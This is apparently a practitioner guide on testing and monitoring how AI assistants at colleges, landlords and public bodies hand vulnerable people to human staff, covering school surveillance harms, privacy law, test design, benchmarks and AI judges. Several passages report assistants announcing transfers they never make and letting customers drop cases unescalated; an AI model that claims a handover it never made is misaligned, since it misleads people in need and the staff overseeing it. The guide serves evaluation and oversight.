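Some of the standards need careful handling in an assistant that answers questions about courses and deadlines. The Department for Education doesn't want products to encourage personal disclosures, so an open question about a pupil's "situation" may go too far. "Would anything make this easier, such as a phone call or more time?" addresses the same need without inviting a disclosure. The standards also discourage statements beginning with "I", which is why the reply to the 17-year-old uses the wording "This chat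 is automated".

The standards require the product to end a session at a time limit that the learner can't bypass. They also list repeated refusal to end a session as a sign of distress. A college therefore has to make sure the time limit can't cut off a frightened student before a member of staff has joined.

If the software flagged every mention of a mental health condition as urgent, it would send a student who asked for extra time because of anxiety to the safeguarding lead. She needs the disability adviser, and the extra alerts could delay the lead's response to someone in danger. It makes more sense to treat a diagnosis on its own as a reason to offer support.

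### Software that scans pupils' messages

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices. This covers much more than messages to an assistant, since pupils may be writing to friends or drafting homework, but the results are still useful because they show what adults do with alerts about children.

*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that Gaggle's software sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in 10 months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. The software flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also deleted photography students' pictures as suspected nudity, and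 staff called the students to the principal's office. Students who had kept copies could show that the software was wrong.

Gaggle says that trained staff check flagged material for false positives before reporting it to schools, according to the AI Incident Database. If they did so in Lawrence, most of the alerts that passed this check were still non-issues. The district said it later adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms, and that the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. That is a serious benefit if the staff's assessments were right. Nobody has published a count of the threats the software missed.

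In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in a year, about 10% of the district's enrolment, according to the Associated Press's *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. A school counsellor there defended even the false alarms because they let her meet pupils she didn't know. Her point is fair when an alert leads to a chat with a counsellor.

Other alerts had much worse consequences. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat with classmates who had been teasing her about her tan. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says officers interrogated and strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school hadn't used the product as intended and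 that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". A Tennessee law passed that year requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so school officials may have felt they had little choice.

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led the authorities to send children to hospital for involuntary mental health examinations 72 times, or about once for every seven alerts. Some of these children may have been in great danger, though the figures don't show how many. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember such examinations as traumatic. Amy Bennett, Lightspeed's chief of staff, said that the company's software helps understaffed schools to be "proactive rather than punitive".

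The companies' evidence of benefit is weak. Gaggle has claimed that it saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, but the digital rights group EFF points out that the company designed the measure itself. The alerts can also expose pupils' private writing. Associated Press' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* describes how reporters who requested records from the Vancouver district received almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted documents by mistake. Anyone with the link could open them without a password.

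Students in Lawrence sued the district in 2025 over what they called "drag-net searches" (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*) of their work. The district asked the judge to dismiss the case, partly because it had stopped using Gaggle. It had replaced Gaggle with a similar product from ManagedMethods (Smith, *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*, Kansas Reflector).

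A college can avoid much of this harm by letting its assistant read only the messages students send it, and by sending alerts to the safeguarding lead rather than the police, so that the lead can talk to the student first. If local law requires a report to the police, the college should know which messages the law covers before it switches the assistant on.

### The parent of a child with special educational needs

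The mother's question about support sounds like a request for information, and the assistant can answer part of it. It can tell her that mainstream schools in England have a special educational needs coordinator, and that parents can request an education, health and care needs assessment. It should explain that this request has to go to the council, which normally has six weeks to decide whether to carry one out. Otherwise, she might think telling the school was enough and wait months for a reply that isn't coming. The assistant shouldn't predict whether her daughter will qualify.

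The coordinator should ring her because of the remark about lunchtimes. A part-time timetable and repeated removal from the classroom are on the Department for Education's list of signs that a child may need extra support. If the school sends the girl home most days, the coordinator should also tell the safeguarding lead. Mowbray Education notes that communication difficulties can prevent children with special educational needs from recognising that they are being abused. A parent's message may be the school's best chance to learn that something is wrong.

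The assistant should accept the mother's account but reveal nothing from the girl's file, including whether she attends the school, until staff have checked who is asking. A violent former partner trying to find the child could send the same message.

In the US, a message like this could have more legal effect, because the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) lets a parent ask the school district to evaluate a child. The district must respond, and if it goes ahead, it usually has 60 days from the parent's consent to finish, unless the state sets a different limit. An American school should therefore send any message that might be such a request to staff the same day, with the time it arrived.

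### Who may see a disclosure in the US

Oklahoma lists IDEA and two privacy laws among the federal laws that AI in its schools must comply with. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act restricts what online services may collect from children under 13. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) matters more for handovers, because it controls who may see a student's education records at schools and colleges that receive federal education money. A chat log that a college keeps under a student's name is probably an education record.

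The college generally needs written consent to show such a record to outsiders. Parents have the right to give that consent and to read the record until the student turns 18 or starts college. Staff with a legitimate educational interest can see it without consent, and so can a contractor doing the school's work under its direct control. In a health or safety emergency, the school may tell anyone who needs the information to protect the student or others, including parents and the police.

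FERPA would therefore allow a college to send the message about dropping out to its crisis team, and to call the student's mother if staff believed the student's life was at risk. It wouldn't justify sending the message to every lecturer. The same reasoning applies to the student with Crohn's disease. The disability office may need medical evidence to arrange an accommodation, but the lecturer usually needs to know only what the accommodation is.

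Another reason an American school shouldn't promise a 15-year-old that a chat is secret is that her parents may be entitled to read it. Teachers in nearly every state also have to report suspected child abuse. If a student writes that her father hits her, the school should report it at once and keep the conversation out of any app or account he can open.

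## Testing the handover before launch and checking it afterwards

A college could test the message about dropping out, confirm that Ms Rowe's phone rings within ten minutes, and still miss a student who words it differently. An accuracy test wouldn't reveal this problem, so the college has to test separately whether the right cases reach staff. The tests need to use invented messages before launch and real conversations afterwards.

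### Building the test set

A test case consists of a message or conversation, the route it should take, and the team that should receive it. Frontline staff can supply most of the cases from old calls, emails and complaints, after changing any details that could identify someone. Two staff members should independently choose the route for each case. If they disagree, the rule is probably unclear, and a manager should fix it before anyone tests the software.

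Staff tend to write clear test messages, so the organisation should also pay people with additional needs to write some and to try the assistant. In *Gap in user understanding*, a scenario from Australian government guidance, a small technical team and a vendor build a chatbot without consulting the public or frontline staff. The pilot version can't recognise diverse accents and is hard to use for people with few digital skills. The team discovers these problems before the public launch but after building the chatbot.

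A narrow test set can produce high scores. *Helping Customers in Distress*, by researchers at the bank NatWest, reports high handover scores, but the test used fixed trigger phrases, and the system blocks messages that aren't in English. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the system would handle a customer who only hints at trouble or writes in Polish.

The set also needs ordinary questions, including some that mention a disability in passing, to reveal needless handovers. Some cases should go through to the duty officer, including a few at 2am on a Sunday, because a test isn't complete until a person accepts the case. Developers will adjust the assistant until it passes the cases they can see, so someone outside the team should keep about a third of the set hidden from them for a final check.

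### Pairs of messages that differ in one fact

In a paired test, two messages are identical except for one fact about the person. Staff decide beforehand whether that fact should change the route.

| Message | Fact that differs | Should the route change? |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant asks when to hand back the keys | Tenant is moving for a job, or their mother held the tenancy and has died | Yes, the bereaved tenant needs staff |
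| Tenant reports mould in a bedroom | A healthy adult sleeps there, or a child with asthma | Yes, the child's case may be an emergency |
| Student asks when the hardship fund closes | Student mentions being dyslexic, or doesn't | No, both need the date now |
| Tenant is locked out tonight | Tenant writes fluent English, or very little | No, both need staff at once |
| Tenant reports a gas smell | Tenant adds "my husband says I'm fussing", or doesn't | No, the husband's opinion doesn't make gas safer |

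Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, used this method on OpenAI's consumer health tool, with 60 medical cases in 16 versions each. One patient, aged 27, had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions that gave only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that added normal test results. Normal blood tests don't make an overdose less likely. A tester who tried only the versions without test results would have concluded that the banner worked.

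A change of wording is sometimes a good reason to change the route, so staff should judge both messages in each pair. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tested AI models on medical questions rewritten in an uncertain tone. One of its analyses covered only the cases where most clinicians gave the same verdict before and after the rewording. If a model's advice changed in one of those cases, the new tone was a poor reason for the change.

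Paired test results need a simple statistical check. Suppose a landlord writes 200 pairs of messages that differ only in how fluent the English is, and in 10 pairs the assistant hands over only one of the two. If those differences were random, the less fluent message would lose the handover in about half of the 10 pairs. If that happens in nine, the landlord should assume that the assistant treats less fluent writers worse, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, only about 2% of the time.

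Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race, but their data were compatible with a rate of underestimated urgency anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher for Black patients.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the assistant hands over all 300 test cases that need staff. If it missed 1% of such cases, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of a perfect score, so the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is about 1%. For other numbers of tests with no misses, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

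| Cases needing staff, all handed over | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A single miss in 300 test cases raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6%. For a service with 5,000 such cases a year, a 1% miss rate would mean missing 50 people. If only 30 of a landlord's 300 test cases come from people with limited English, the landlord learns very little about the miss rate for that group, even if the assistant passes every test.

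The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Three hundred rewordings of ten stories might provide little more evidence than ten tests, in which case the miss rate could be as high as 26%. The upper limit on the miss rate also applies only to messages like those in the test set. Language models can respond differently to the same message, so testers should run each case several times and count it as a failure if the assistant misses it in any run.

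### What published benchmarks show about escalation

Several benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, now check whether a model passes cases to a person, but some use a rule that would be wrong for vulnerable people. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer service assistants, includes a telecoms policy under which the assistant must transfer a customer "if and only if" it can't handle the request itself. An assistant that followed this rule at a housing association would explain payment plans to the tenant with a hearing on Thursday instead of passing the case to staff.

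Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaChatBench*, tested 20 models on tasks that included 132 customer service cases. A language model played the customer, and the researchers changed one trait at a time, so the same case might involve someone who gives up easily or someone who wants every decision explained. In 34 of the cases, the company's policy required the assistant to refuse a request, take a callback number and notify a manager. The worst model completed 17% of these conversations correctly and the best 96%. (Some of the failures were skipped record checks rather than missed escalations.)

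The 14 models in the main comparison completed 71.6% of these cases with a neutral customer, but 47.7% with one who gave up early. The models still usually made the right decision, but when the customer typed "never mind" after the refusal, the assistant let them go without taking a number or telling anyone. An assistant for vulnerable people should therefore open the case before it delivers bad news.

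The test also found needless handovers. When the assistant had already approved a request and the customer asked why the problem occurred, 31.2% of conversations were handed to a manager, compared with 3.8% for the neutral customer. The simulated customers wanted help with orders and memberships, and none were ill or about to lose a home. Thirty-four cases are also too few to rank similar models.

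Medical tests involve stakes closer to those of a missed handover. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to hospital immediately, in 52% of emergency trials. That figure is based on only two conditions, and an asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool made no such errors on four textbook emergencies, including stroke. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that three models answering respiratory questions underestimated the urgency in 8%, 16% and 22% of 50 high-risk responses each.

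### The Open Data Institute's test on UK government questions

The Open Data Institute, a London non-profit that works on trustworthy data, led a test closer to what councils and landlords need. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 22,066 questions and answers from 2,781 pages of GOV.UK. They imitated how people ask for advice on forums such as Reddit, and gave each imaginary asker an age, education and income. They then asked 11 models a sample of the questions, split each reply into separate claims, and checked these against the expected answer.

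Average scores ranged from about 0.75 to 0.87 out of 1. Median scores were higher, mostly above 0.9, so the typical answer was good but some were very bad. In examples published by the Open Data Institute, one model's answer listed a court order as a requirement for adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate, and another's answer to a pregnant woman listed a grant she could get in Scotland, though it isn't available there.

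Models declined to answer between 0% and 1.6% of questions, depending on the model and the instructions. This suggests a landlord can't rely on a model to decline questions it can't answer correctly. But every question had an answer on GOV.UK, so the test can't show whether models decline when they should. The test also counted advice to consult an expert as an ordinary answer.

The test has other weaknesses. A model wrote both the questions and the expected answers, and people checked only a sample of 100. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, judged the answers and was also one of the 11 models tested. The models answered from a short instruction, whereas GOV.UK Chat searches approved pages first, so the scores don't apply to such a system. The questions are public, so an organisation can still use them as ordinary cases in its own test set.

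### Using an AI judge to label transcripts

Staff can't read every test conversation, so most benchmarks use a language model as a judge, which labels each transcript against a written standard. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots respond to suicide risk by having the judge answer up to 35 narrow questions, most of them yes or no. One of the five things the judge rates is whether the chatbot guides the person to human care. The judge's ratings matched clinicians' ratings about as well as the clinicians' ratings matched each other (0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Narrow questions also make it easier to see why a conversation failed.

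The method works less well on other material. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, had five AI judges mark the same customer service conversations, counting an appropriate transfer to staff as a success. One model's pass rate was 33.8% according to the strictest judge and 58.6% according to the most lenient. All five ranked that model first, so judges seem better at comparing assistants than at measuring how good one is.

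Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, asked models whether an agent had escalated exactly when a customer had raised the same unresolved problem three times. A small model was right 56% of the time, and two strong ones were right 78% and 89% of the time. Breaking the rule into smaller questions and combining the answers with ordinary code raised the small model's accuracy to 82%.

Each organisation needs its own evidence that an AI judge works. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports that a judge at Alibaba matched human raters on 95% of empathy labels. At NatWest, agreement on empathy and frustration was only about 60%. Staff should label a few hundred of their own transcripts and compare their labels with the judge's.

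The judge should count a reply that only gives out a phone number as signposting, not as a handover. Otherwise, an assistant that answered every frightened tenant with "please call our office" would get a perfect score.

An assistant's promise to transfer someone isn't enough either. *MemComposer* (2026) instructs a judge to distinguish a correct transfer, in which the assistant uses the transfer tool and tells the customer, from a fake one that it only announces. Deng and colleagues likewise gave no credit for an escalation that the assistant promised but never entered. Ordinary software can check in the case log whether the assistant entered the escalation and whether a member of staff accepted the case. The judge then only has to decide whether the case needed staff.

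Counting how often an assistant offers a handover, instead of how often one happens, can be misleading. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a live trial in which a redesigned assistant offered to connect people to a human in 2.5% of its replies, down from 9.6%, but the rate of actual handovers barely changed (8.2% compared with 8.6%).

### Finding missed handovers after launch

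Handovers are easy to check because staff see them. To find missed handovers, someone has to read a random sample of the conversations that staff never see.

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 conversations in a quarter without handing them over, and staff read 500 of these chosen at random. They find two that needed a person. The best estimate is that 0.4% needed one, or 40 missed handovers, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 144. If the assistant handed over another 450 cases that did need staff, its recall (the share of cases needing a person that it handed over) is about 92%. Recall could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99%, so reporting only the 92% would hide how uncertain the estimate is.

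Readers will find more misses if they concentrate on conversations where misses are likely, such as those about arrears or those where the person asked the same thing twice. But they must then weight the results to estimate the total. Say they read 300 of 1,000 suspicious conversations and find nine misses, then read 200 of the other 9,000 and find one. Each miss in the first group represents about 3.3 misses, and the one in the second group represents 45, so the estimated total is 75. Without weighting, they would apply the overall rate of ten misses in 500 to all 10,000 conversations and estimate 200.

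An AI judge can search all 10,000 conversations for more missed handovers, but its count shouldn't be used as the estimate. If there were 40 missed handovers, and the judge found 32 of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the other conversations, it would flag about 230 in total.

Readers should start within a day or two of the conversation, because the tenant may still need help. When they find a case, they must pass it to staff immediately and fill in the spreadsheet later. Managers can plant cases to check that readers are paying attention, as they can with staff who review drafts.

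### Why the containment rate misleads

The containment rate counts everyone who doesn't reach staff as a success, including people who gave up. Suppose two assistants each have 1,000 conversations and hand over 100. With the first, 850 of the remaining people get what they need and 50 give up. With the second, 600 get what they need and 300 give up. Both have a containment rate of 90%. An organisation can also raise the rate by hiding the button for reaching staff.

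The simulated customers who typed "never mind" would have improved that measure too. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) uses a stricter one, the self-service rate, defined as the share of support needs resolved without escalation to a person. The self-service rate is better as long as someone checks that the needs were resolved and doesn't infer it from the customer's silence.

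Containment still has some use in planning how many staff to have on duty, and a sudden jump may mean that the handover has broken. It just shouldn't be a target, least of all in the supplier's contract. Four other measures are more informative:

| Measure | How to count it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missed handovers by group | Random samples, with extra conversations from small groups | The organisation may not know who belongs to a group |
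| Time until a person responds | From the first message that needed staff to a reply from a named person, including the slowest tenth | Automatic acknowledgements may count as replies |
| Repeat contact | Same person and problem within a week, through any channel | People who have given up don't come back |
| Outcome | Whether, weeks later, the repair is done or the student is still enrolled | Many other things affect it |

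Measuring how the assistant affects outcomes requires a comparison. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* recommends recording how the service performs before the AI is introduced, and planning from the start to look at effects on different groups. It also suggests randomising when people get access. A landlord with 20 estates could randomly choose ten to get the assistant in spring, keep the phone line open for all 20, and compare how long it takes to repair dangerous faults in each group.

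An assistant can also reach a good outcome without following the required process. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models through 120 tasks in regulated services, including government benefits. In 55.5% of runs, the model got the right result but failed on a required step, such as giving the customer a notice they were entitled to. The grading was strict, because one failed check failed the whole run, and the experts who reviewed the rules were software engineers, not lawyers. Even so, an outcome measure won't show that a tenant who got her repair was never told about her right to temporary accommodation.

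### Routine checks on the Ombudsman's chatbot

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *LGSCO Chatbot*, a public record from July 2026, describes how a small public body checks its assistant. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about English councils and care providers. Its chatbot explains how to complain and handles an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 interactions a month. Staff monitor it daily. The software lists questions it couldn't answer and suggests improvements, which staff accept or dismiss every week. A technology group meets monthly to review the effect.

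This routine is realistic for a small organisation, but it is better at finding gaps than mistakes, because a question that the chatbot answered confidently and wrongly won't be on the list of unanswered ones. The record doesn't include reading a random sample of conversations. Reading a hundred a month at three minutes each would take only five hours a month, and a year without a miss would put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 0.25%.

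The main measures of success are forms of containment, such as fewer calls to staff and fewer premature complaints. Fewer premature complaints could mean that people now complain to their council first, as they should, or that some people with a valid complaint gave up. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman has limited this risk by keeping its phone, online and postal routes open. People can also still complain if the chatbot suggests they can't, and a person then reviews the complaint.

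The software deletes transcripts after a month. This protects privacy, but staff can't investigate an incident that somebody reports in week six. An organisation could keep conversations under investigation for longer and delete the rest on time.

### Incidents, pauses and retesting

A missed handover that harmed someone, or easily could have, needs a review within days. The review group should include a frontline manager, someone who understands the software, someone who knows the relevant law or safeguarding rules, and a tenant or student representative. Neither the supplier nor a manager with a target for how many conversations the assistant handles without staff should chair it.

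The group first makes sure that somebody has contacted the person and put right what they can. It then works out where the handover failed. Perhaps no rule covered the case, the classifier missed it, or the alert went to someone on leave. Staff should search for other conversations that failed in the same way, and add the message to the test set with a few paired versions.

Some events shouldn't wait for a meeting:

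| Event | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| The assistant keeps a case involving danger or the loss of a home | Staff take every question of that kind until the cause is known |
| Alerts don't reach anyone | The assistant stops taking cases that might need staff, and shows a staffed phone line and emergency numbers |
| Misses in the monthly sample rise well above normal | Staff take the kinds of question affected |
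| One group has clearly more misses | The assistant offers staff at the start of every conversation until the gap closes |

"Well above normal" should be defined as a number. If a monthly sample usually contains one miss, three or more will occur by chance about once a year, but four or more only about once in four years. Four is therefore a reasonable trigger for minor misses, though a single miss is enough if it is of the most serious kind.

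The duty manager must be able to pause the assistant at night without anyone else's approval and without first having to justify the lost savings. The organisation also has to plan where people will go for help during a pause, since sending a thousand extra questions to three officers would delay the urgent cases too.

The tests need repeating when the model changes, because *Act or Escalate?* found that even models from the same family can have very different thresholds for escalating. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's supplier lets customers switch models from a dropdown menu, and it would be wise to restrict that menu to someone who has the test results. Belli and colleagues warn that companies can alter closed models without notice, so it is worth running the same test set every month even when nothing seems to have changed.

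The safest way to compare two models is to let the new one process copies of live conversations without replying to anyone. Staff then read every case that the two models routed differently. Comparing the total number of misses isn't enough, because each model might miss five cases out of 300 but not the same five. The new model still has to go through all 300 tests even if the old one has a clean record, and staff have to check calibration again.

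When a policy or law changes, staff must correct the expected routes in the test cases before rerunning them. A landlord still using October's test set after the second phase of Awaab's Law began would have marked the assistant correct for treating a sparking socket as a routine repair. New opening hours, a new supplier or a rewritten page of guidance can also break a handover. After a small edit, rerunning the related cases and a random selection of the others should be enough. After a new model or a serious incident, the assistant should pass the whole set, then handle perhaps a tenth of conversations for a fortnight while staff read every conversation it handles.
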